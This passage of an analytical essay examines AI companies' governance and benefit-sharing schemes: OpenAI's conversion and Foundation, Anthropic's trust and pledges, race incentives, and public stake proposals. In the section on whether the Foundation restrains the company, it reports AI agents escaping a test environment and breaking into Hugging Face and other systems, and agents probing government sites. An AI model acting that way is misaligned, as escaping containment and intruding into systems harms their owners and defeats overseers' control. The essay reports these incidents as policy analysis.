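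That conclusion depends on how soon the money arrives, because C is fixed in the table, while OpenAI had agreed to let the caps grow by 20 percent a year. If the $500 billion grew at that rate, it would reach $3.1 trillion after ten years and $7.7 trillion after fifteen. An OpenAI worth $5 trillion would leave the nonprofit $1.9 trillion after ten years and nothing after fifteen. The nonprofit would get more under the cap than from its 26 percent stake only if OpenAI reached $5 trillion within about 11 years. The trade was therefore bad for the nonprofit if AGI comes as quickly as OpenAI's leaders expect, but may have been good if it comes later.

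The value of C is also uncertain. If C were $330 billion, which covers only the older investors' claims after one increase, the break-even value would be $446 billion, and the nonprofit would have been better off with the cap on the day of the conversion.

The formula leaves out several other things. A small part of C belonged to the nonprofit. New share issues will dilute the nonprofit's 26 percent stake, as would any stock the company gives to the public. The warrant would increase the stake, but only at valuations above roughly $5 trillion, even if OpenAI issued no new shares. The formula also assumes that OpenAI would be worth the same under either structure, although OpenAI argued that converting would let it raise more money by removing the cap. In the best case, that benefit would have to raise OpenAI's value from $5 trillion to about $17 trillion for the nonprofit's stake to match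 the $4.5 trillion it would have received under the cap.

The more important change for competition is in what investors gain from taking risks. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a cautious plan that is certain to make it worth $400 billion and a rushed one with a 10 percent chance of making it worth $5 trillion and a 90 percent chance of leaving it worthless. If C is again $500 billion, the expected payoffs in billions of dollars are as follows.

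| Who is paid | Cautious plan | Rushed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and staff under the cap | 400 | 50 |
| Nonprofit under the cap | 0 | 450 |
| Investors and staff now | 296 | 370 |
| Foundation now | 104 | 130 |

Under the cap, investors would prefer the cautious plan, while the nonprofit would make more money from the rushed one. Since the conversion, both would make more from the rushed plan. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, describing the new structure as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". The warrant strengthens the incentive to rush because it rewards the Foundation only for very fast growth by a fixed date.

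The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission and can still choose caution. The old profit cap probably did little to make investors cautious until shortly before the conversion, when OpenAI's value approached the limit.

### How the Foundation has used its money

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI stock worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The total, about $167 billion, made it the largest American charity by assets, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it owned.

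That ratio is a little unfair, because the Foundation started the year with only about $14 million on hand and received its stock at the end of October. Its grants had already grown from the $7.6 million recorded for 2024 in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025). The Foundation has since committed more. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged at least $1 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

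$1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets. American law generally requires a private foundation, the usual form for a charity with one rich donor, to distribute about 5 percent of its investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion. The law also limits how much of a single business a private foundation may own. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which is not subject to the payout rule.

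The Foundation has a practical reason to give slowly. Its wealth is mostly shares in an unlisted company, and it would have to sell billions of dollars' worth to give on that scale. Some other nonprofits doubt its independence as well as its speed. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI had also subpoenaed nonprofits that criticized it, as part of litigation over the restructuring. A charity that wants a grant from the Foundation may hesitate to criticize OpenAI. Critics of benefit sharing fear that it gives companies this kind of political cover.

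### Whether the Foundation restrains the company

When the conversion closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, although it lasted only four days.

Better evidence emerged in 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. This is the clearest sign that a public-interest body has slowed a leading AI company. But Kolter's public account omits which models the committee delayed and for how long. The committee also predates the conversion, so some of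 the delays may have happened under the profit cap.

The committee often reviews other people's decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees the result. Its members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Ten months after the conversion, the Foundation had not named the second director who would serve only on its board. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

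A serious test came that July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

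The attorneys general wanted directors to make safety decisions like these without regard to profit. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI may have resumed so quickly because it was in a hurry, but it may also simply not have understood what the agents were doing. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI's structure.

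OpenAI's written commitments have weakened in one respect. In May 2026 it published a second safety framework to comply with European rules and SB 53, a California AI safety law under which breaking this framework can lead to penalties. Not For Private Gain notes that the new framework mostly covers models in use outside the company, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal models like those that attacked Hugging Face. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its team assessing catastrophic risks in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

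### The pauses in training

OpenAI has also slowed down voluntarily. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing some training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It was responding to the attack and to a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

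A broader pause followed within a month. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. An Associated Press report published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites in Unexpected Ways*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. That may be the date of the public announcement.

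OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. It is not publicly known whether its executives or the safety committee ordered the pause. If the committee did, the pause would be strong evidence that the Foundation's control rights affect the race. If the executives did, it would show only that a company with ordinary shareholders will sometimes stop after an alarming incident, particularly when lawmakers are pressing it to.

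Either way, the pauses are evidence against the crudest version of the profit-motive objection, that a company that can make unlimited profits never slows down. Eleven days is a significant delay when rivals release models every few weeks. But OpenAI stopped only after things had gone wrong, and it resumed work before a competitor could have gained much.

### The lawsuit and the plan to list shares

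Musk's lawsuit could have reopened the whole settlement, but he lost. If the jury decided only that he had sued too late, the verdict leaves open whether the conversion betrayed the nonprofit's mission. Musk also had a conflict of interest in defending that mission, because he owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's defeat. Now that he has lost, the attorneys general are the main outsiders who can hold the Foundation to its promises.

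OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), but said it had not decided when. The Foundation's right to appoint directors should survive a listing, because the company can't weaken the Class N shares, which carry that right, without the Foundation's consent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right will survive and that the safety committee will keep its contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety.

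A stock market listing would let far more shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, because the minimum holding required to sue would fall from billions of dollars to $2 million. The mission-only rule should protect directors who delay a model for safety reasons, but they would have less protection if they slowed down for any other reason. The Foundation could more easily use its shares to fund grants. Its directors could also estimate from the daily share price how much investors thought a delay had cost the Foundation.

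## Anthropic's trust and its founders' giving pledges

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has never capped its investors' returns. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a company with ordinary investors. It is a public benefit corporation, but that status requires little of its directors, so Anthropic relies on a trust that elects most of the board. Its founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth.

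If the trust uses its votes, it can change a decision while the company is making it. A pledge only changes where a founder's money goes afterwards, and it may make a founder who cares about the giving even more eager for the company to beat its rivals.

### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) introduced a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise from one out of five to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely.

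The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. In November of that year, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. In its filing for the sale, it created five classes of stock and offered the public only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The table draws on that filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and on Zinner's (2026) summary of the final version in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

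| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
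| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, but neither can vote for a director. (At OpenAI, the name Class N means nearly the opposite, the shares its Foundation uses to appoint the board.) If outside investors push a company to race, Anthropic has removed much of their power to do so.

Anthropic's trust has control rights but no income rights, whereas the dividends that Hertz criticizes provide income without control. The OpenAI Foundation has both, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has a financial reason to approve gambles. But the trustees are also weaker, because the Foundation can replace all of OpenAI's directors, while the trust can replace only the directors it appoints.

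### What limits the trust

The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. Zinner notes that one of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trust fills only three by itself. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it chose, resigned in May 2026. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust still had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for more than four months before the share sale because it had left a seat empty. It may have struggled to find a qualified person without a conflict of interest, and such a conflict is presumably why Kreps left.

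In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A writer using the name loops looked for the provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, but it wasn't there. It was presumably in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

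After the share-offering document came out later that month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is some protection against Amazon and Google, which might want to abolish the trust to protect their returns. But the founders and employees also own a lot of stock and have spent years trying to make Anthropic succeed. Together they could get their way by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get Altman back in 2023.

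Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but describes it as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trust's choice of directors supports that description. Its three appointees in office in October were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was for extreme cases, such as making sure that executives check a model for catastrophic risks even if that means not being first to market. But companies race largely through ordinary commercial decisions, like how many chips to order and when to release a model. The trust is not publicly known to have requested any delays, whereas OpenAI's safety committee requested two, according to Kolter's testimony.

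### What the founders and staff have promised

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. When Fortune (2026) reported this in January, Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the value of the pledges in November at $112 billion, based on the offering price of $83 a share.

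The share-offering document calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. The founders also can't sell most of their shares yet, because their lockup lasts up to a year. Unlike signatories of the Windfall Clause, they are already rich and can still change their minds, so whether they give will soon test Hertz's prediction about owners who promise to share later.

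Employees' pledges are firmer than the founders'. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. The match would average 2.3 to 1 and cost shareholders about 3 percent of the company.

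Some of the stock is in donor-advised funds. Donors can recommend grants from these funds but can't take back what they put in, and the funds have no deadline for passing it on to charities. Many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so part of the $23 billion has been pledged but not yet given.

### How giving affects the wish to win

For a founder who cares only about personal wealth, giving away 80 percent works like a flat levy and changes no decisions.

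A generous founder may have more reason to race. If winning doubled a founder's stake from $20 billion to $40 billion, the second $20 billion would add little for someone who kept it all, because they could already buy almost anything. A founder who gave away 80 percent would have another $16 billion for charity, which would save 3.2 million lives if charities could save one for every $5,000.

A generous founder would have this motive even without the pledge. Someone who cares that much about strangers should also care about an AI disaster that could kill those strangers. But the example suggests that a founder's generosity is a poor reason to expect the company to slow down.

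Larks's worry about executives giving away other people's money doesn't apply to the founders' pledges, which cover only their own shares, but it does apply in a milder form to the staff match. An employee who pledges one share at the three-to-one rate sends four to charity. If the employee values a dollar of charity at 50 cents of personal money, those four shares are worth as much to them as two kept shares, so a rise in the share price matters twice as much as before. An employee who values a dollar of charity at less than 25 cents would lose by pledging. Anyone who gains by pledging therefore has a larger stake in Anthropic's share price afterwards.

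### Pausing when rivals do not

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. A 2024 revision added an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small.

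In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The new promise is therefore weakest in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

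Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, as quoted in CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for 'pacing the frontier' of AI race* (2026). By Mowshowitz's reading of the share-offering document, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals don't, but the rest of the plan depends on the whole industry. He also reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI, by contrast, did stop its most advanced training on its own for eleven days that autumn, though only after an incident.

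Anthropic's contracts make a long pause expensive. Zinner estimates that it has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. But Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the share sale, which raised roughly another $117 billion. Anthropic could afford to stop for weeks or months, but stopping for years would be much harder, regardless of who elected its directors.

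### How fast its models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, a combined score on many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

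The result depends on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be true, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position.

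Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) set this finding beside Amodei's essay. The contrast is a little unfair, since most of the year that METR measured came before the essay. Faster progress also doesn't prove carelessness. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

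The timing of events gives little support to the idea that the trust slows Anthropic down. The company's clearest act of restraint was holding back an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The founders' caution is a better explanation for that decision, because the trust's forerunner was not due to elect its first director until 2023. In February 2026, the trust gained the right to elect four directors, and the same month Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. But competition had become much fiercer by then, and the company might have moved even faster without the trust.

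### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic justifies competing by arguing that a careful company has to be near the front to do any good. In its 2023 account of the trust, it argued that effective safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which commercial success helps to pay for. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first policy, which is some evidence that this happened. But Anthropic's influence can also weaken safety practices, since a rival that doesn't promise to pause alone can now point out that Anthropic no longer does either.

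Critics answer that any developer can use this argument to justify racing, as long as it trusts itself more than the others. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about Google in 2015. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, however sincere Amodei might be.

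The race model helps clarify the disagreement. Suppose a leader is ahead of its only rival by 0.4, and every company has an enmity of 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8. If a new company joins and comes within 0.1 of the leader, the safety level falls to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent even though the newcomer never wins. A newcomer whose founders deeply distrust the leader would have a higher enmity and push safety lower still. The model leaves out any safety research that the newcomer shares with its rivals, which would have to be extremely valuable to offset the added risk.

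The case for Anthropic staying in the race in late 2026 is stronger than the case for joining was in 2021, because OpenAI and Google are so close to it. If two other companies are already within 0.1 of each other, a third company just behind them can drop out without making the leader any safer, and the world loses the third company's research. But this is a case for staying in business with good models, which Anthropic could do without trying to be first.

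## Voluntary gifts of stock to the public

Anthropic's founders have promised money to charities they will pick themselves. OpenAI's leaders have suggested that AI companies give some of their stock to the whole American public.

Altman has promoted versions of this idea since at least 2021, when he proposed the American Equity Fund in an essay called *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would have paid its 2.5 percent annual tax in their own shares. Two years of the tax would have moved about 5 percent of each company to the public, and ten years about 22 percent. In 2025 he pitched a donation of equity to the Trump administration as part of a plan for a national wealth fund, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI*. President Trump had signed an order calling for such a fund that February. In June 2025, OpenAI's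 *Ideas to power democratic AI* recommended giving local communities stakes in AI infrastructure and energy projects. A donation is a much smaller commitment for the companies than the 2021 plan, because it happens once and the tax would have recurred every year.

### The public wealth fund in OpenAI's policy paper

OpenAI made the idea public on 6 April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth AI brings.

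The paper is vague about who would pay into the fund, and The Decoder pointed out that this leaves the financing open. A passage quoted by Futurism leaves this for governments and the companies to settle between them. If taxpayers provided the money, the fund would buy shares from the companies' present owners at the market price, which would cost those owners nothing, whereas a fund seeded with donated shares would make them poorer.

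The paper is more specific about the fund's investments, which could be diversified, long-term assets covering both AI companies and the many other firms that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, but the paper doesn't specify the fund's size or a formula for the payments. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered grants of up to $100,000 for work that developed them. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses.

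Futurism objected that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could instead expand programmes it already understands, such as unemployment insurance. Diversifying would partly address this, because a fund that also owned banks and supermarkets would survive if OpenAI went bankrupt. But share prices tend to fall together in a recession, when people most need the money.

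Other critics were more suspicious of the motive behind the paper, calling it a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). This repeats the political claim, which had a more concrete target three months later.

### The talks about a 5 percent stake

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share of its stock into a single vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and helps pay residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI would donate its shares, so the government would pay nothing for them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1 to 5 percent and said the terms could still change.

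Much else was undecided. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentioned putting the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that a 2025 law created for children. Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (2026) reported that the plan might need an act of Congress and that it was unclear whether other AI companies supported it.

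Altman's stated reason was that a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI with the public. The *FT* (2026) also described a company trying to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration". OpenAI had faced such an obstacle in late June, when it delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A few days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) noted that both companies also needed to reduce uncertainty about regulation before listing their shares.

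The talks had been going on for more than a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, so the offer probably didn't start as a response to the delay, despite the timing. But the delay would have given OpenAI another reason to want the administration on its side.

Trump liked the idea. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public partners in the AI revolution, which he said "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said of the American people that "it would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He planned to meet AI executives to discuss the idea. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed public ownership. In response to Senator Sanders's plan for a 50 percent stake, he warned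 that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way.

In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both outlined plans for sharing AI wealth with the public, and Anthropic pledged 5 percent to a public benefit fund. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the government talks in July. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the government has received OpenAI stock or agreed on terms for receiving it.

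### What each American would receive

OpenAI's value has risen since the talks became public. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The table divides a 5 percent stake among about 342 million Americans, with the fund paying out an assumed return of 4 percent a year. The last row uses a combined value of $7.7 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, from Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*.

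| What the fund owns | Value of the stake | Per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI at its March value | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI at its November value | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
| 5 percent of all four companies | $385 billion | $1,126 | $45 |

A family of four would get about $29 a year from OpenAI's gift. If OpenAI's value quadrupled to $5 trillion, the family would get about $117 a year. To pay every American $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth roughly $171 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

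OpenAI is losing money and has no profits to distribute, so to pay even the $7 a year, the fund would have to sell some shares each year or swap them for investments that produce income. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, the post on the blog Werd I/O that raised the example of Intel, argues that dividends on this scale can't replace lost wages, and the arithmetic supports this. The post also objects that people who lost their jobs to AI would come to depend on the success of the companies responsible, but $7 a year is too little for anyone to depend on.

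The gift would cost OpenAI's owners more than any one citizen would seem to gain. If the company issued new shares for the fund, every existing stake would shrink by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the company at the 2025 conversion, and if it still held that much, about $16 billion of the gift would come out of its stake. The foundation, a charity whose legal beneficiaries are all of humanity, would in effect be paying for a benefit to Americans.

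### Why the gift would not slow OpenAI down

A 5 percent stake works like a flat levy, so it would not change which plan paid OpenAI's shareholders best. The public would own part of the company that won the race, but the losing company's shareholders would be no better off, so they would have as much reason as before to hurry.

Votes could change this, but only in large numbers or under different rules. The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, so a government with 5 percent of the ordinary stock could not put anyone on the board. US Vice President JD Vance has said that labour unions are an important model for sharing AI's gains because workers should have "a seat at the table", which this gift would not give to workers or anyone else.

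A 5 percent stake would give a public fund one legal power of some use, the ability to sue OpenAI's directors by itself over how they balance profit against the public benefit. At the November value, bringing such a suit alone requires holding $25 billion of stock. But a stock market listing would give far smaller shareholders the same power, and a fund that depends on the share price might not want to use it. If the shares went into millions of children's accounts instead, it is unclear who would organize a lawsuit.

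Shareholders could still gain overall if the gift improves OpenAI's relations with the government. They would own 95 percent of the company instead of all of it, so they would break even if the gift raised OpenAI's value by about 5.3 percent (1/0.95 − 1), or $66 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company that expects the government to decide when it can release its main products might well value the government's goodwill that highly.

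A gift of stock could make the race faster if it makes the government less likely to block a fast plan. Suppose OpenAI can follow a cautious plan that makes it worth $1,000 billion, or a fast plan that makes it worth $1,500 billion if the government allows it and $500 billion if the government blocks it. With a 60 percent chance of being blocked, the fast plan is worth $900 billion on average, so OpenAI chooses the cautious one. If giving the public 5 percent of its stock lowers that chance to 40 percent, the fast plan is worth $1,100 billion on average. Shareholders keep $1,045 billion of that, which is more than the $1,000 billion they would have under the cautious plan without the gift.

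The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a stake would make the government that much more lenient. But a gift that led to leniency would be worse than a flat levy, because it would make risky plans more attractive.

### A government that owns what it regulates

The main dispute about the proposal is whether a 5 percent stake would make the government more lenient. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory "may think twice before intervening aggressively" over safety or competition. Brad Stone, the editor of Bloomberg Businessweek, suspects that this is one reason AI executives are so willing to volunteer their stock. Blueprint for Free Speech quotes both, along with Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who argue that public ownership makes "corporate influence on the government more likely"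 and would rather see governments regulate AI as they do airlines and drug companies. Axios noted that the government would have money at stake when it considered limiting the release of an OpenAI model.

The sums involved make the purely fiscal version of this worry look weak. A stake of $62.5 billion is a little over 1 percent of what the federal government collects in a year. The government also already has a larger claim on companies' profits through the 21 percent corporate tax. If OpenAI made a taxable profit of $100, the government would collect $21 in tax, and a 5 percent stake would entitle it to about $4 of the remaining $79. An official inclined to spare OpenAI for the sake of revenue would therefore have most of the motive without any shares.

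But officials can watch a share price every day, unlike tax revenue, and take credit when it rises. The profits tax also applies to every company, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would make the government richer when customers left Google for OpenAI. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would mostly remove that incentive to favour one company. The fund would still depend on the value of the industry, so a safety rule that cost every developer money would cost the fund money too.

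The design in the April paper would weaken the conflict of interest further. A fund that sold most of its donated AI shares and invested across the whole economy would gain little from lenient treatment of OpenAI, and it would lose if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy. The talks reported in July concerned a fund for AI companies' own stock, which is more worrying if the fund keeps the stock instead of selling it.

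Werd I/O concedes two counterexamples, taxed but tightly controlled cigarettes and Britain's promotion of electric cars. Both are fair, but they are less reassuring than they seem. A cigarette tax discourages smoking by raising the price, so the revenue and the health policy partly work together, whereas a shareholder gains when the company sells more. Tobacco regulation was also slow. The US surgeon general warned in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, but Congress did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco until 2009. The industry's lobbying probably explains that delay better than tax revenue does, but AI regulators may need to act much faster.

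Intel is a closer precedent. In August 2025 the US government took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, paid with grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it gained a large interest in the share price but almost no control. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. After the deal, as Werd I/O notes, the administration supported the company.

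The stake was not clearly the reason for the government's support. Trump had already begun praising Tan after they met on 11 August, eleven days before the deal, and his administration wanted chips made in America whoever owned Intel. The shares may still have helped settle the dispute, which is roughly what the FT thought OpenAI was hoping for. The Intel case is also weak evidence about safety rules, because the dispute was over the company's chief executive and not over whether its chips were safe to sell.

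Other companies may provide more evidence. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration held stakes in about 20 private companies by June 2026, including mineral, chip and quantum computing firms. The most informative case would be a regulator having to make a decision that hurt a company the government partly owned. GPT-5.6 was not such a case, because the administration owned no part of OpenAI when it asked for a delay.

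## Compulsory public ownership and the left's debate over it

OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its stock, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that would take 50 percent of the stock of every large AI company, with voting rights. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article of 1 June 2026, Sanders argued that the companies trained their models on the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result and be able to block decisions that hurt people. If ownership is the underlying problem, as critics of benefit sharing say, a plan like this should slow the race.

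Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no other sponsor and no action after the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee that day. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. But about seven in ten Americans said in a June survey that the government should require AI companies to hand over half their stock, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

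### What the companies would hand over

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust as training methods improve. The bill therefore covers chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

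Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to give the fund half, which would halve every existing holder's stake. If the OpenAI Foundation still holds 26 percent of OpenAI, its stake would fall to 13 percent. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company would also have to give the fund a free share for every share it later issued to investors or employees, to keep the fund's stake at half.

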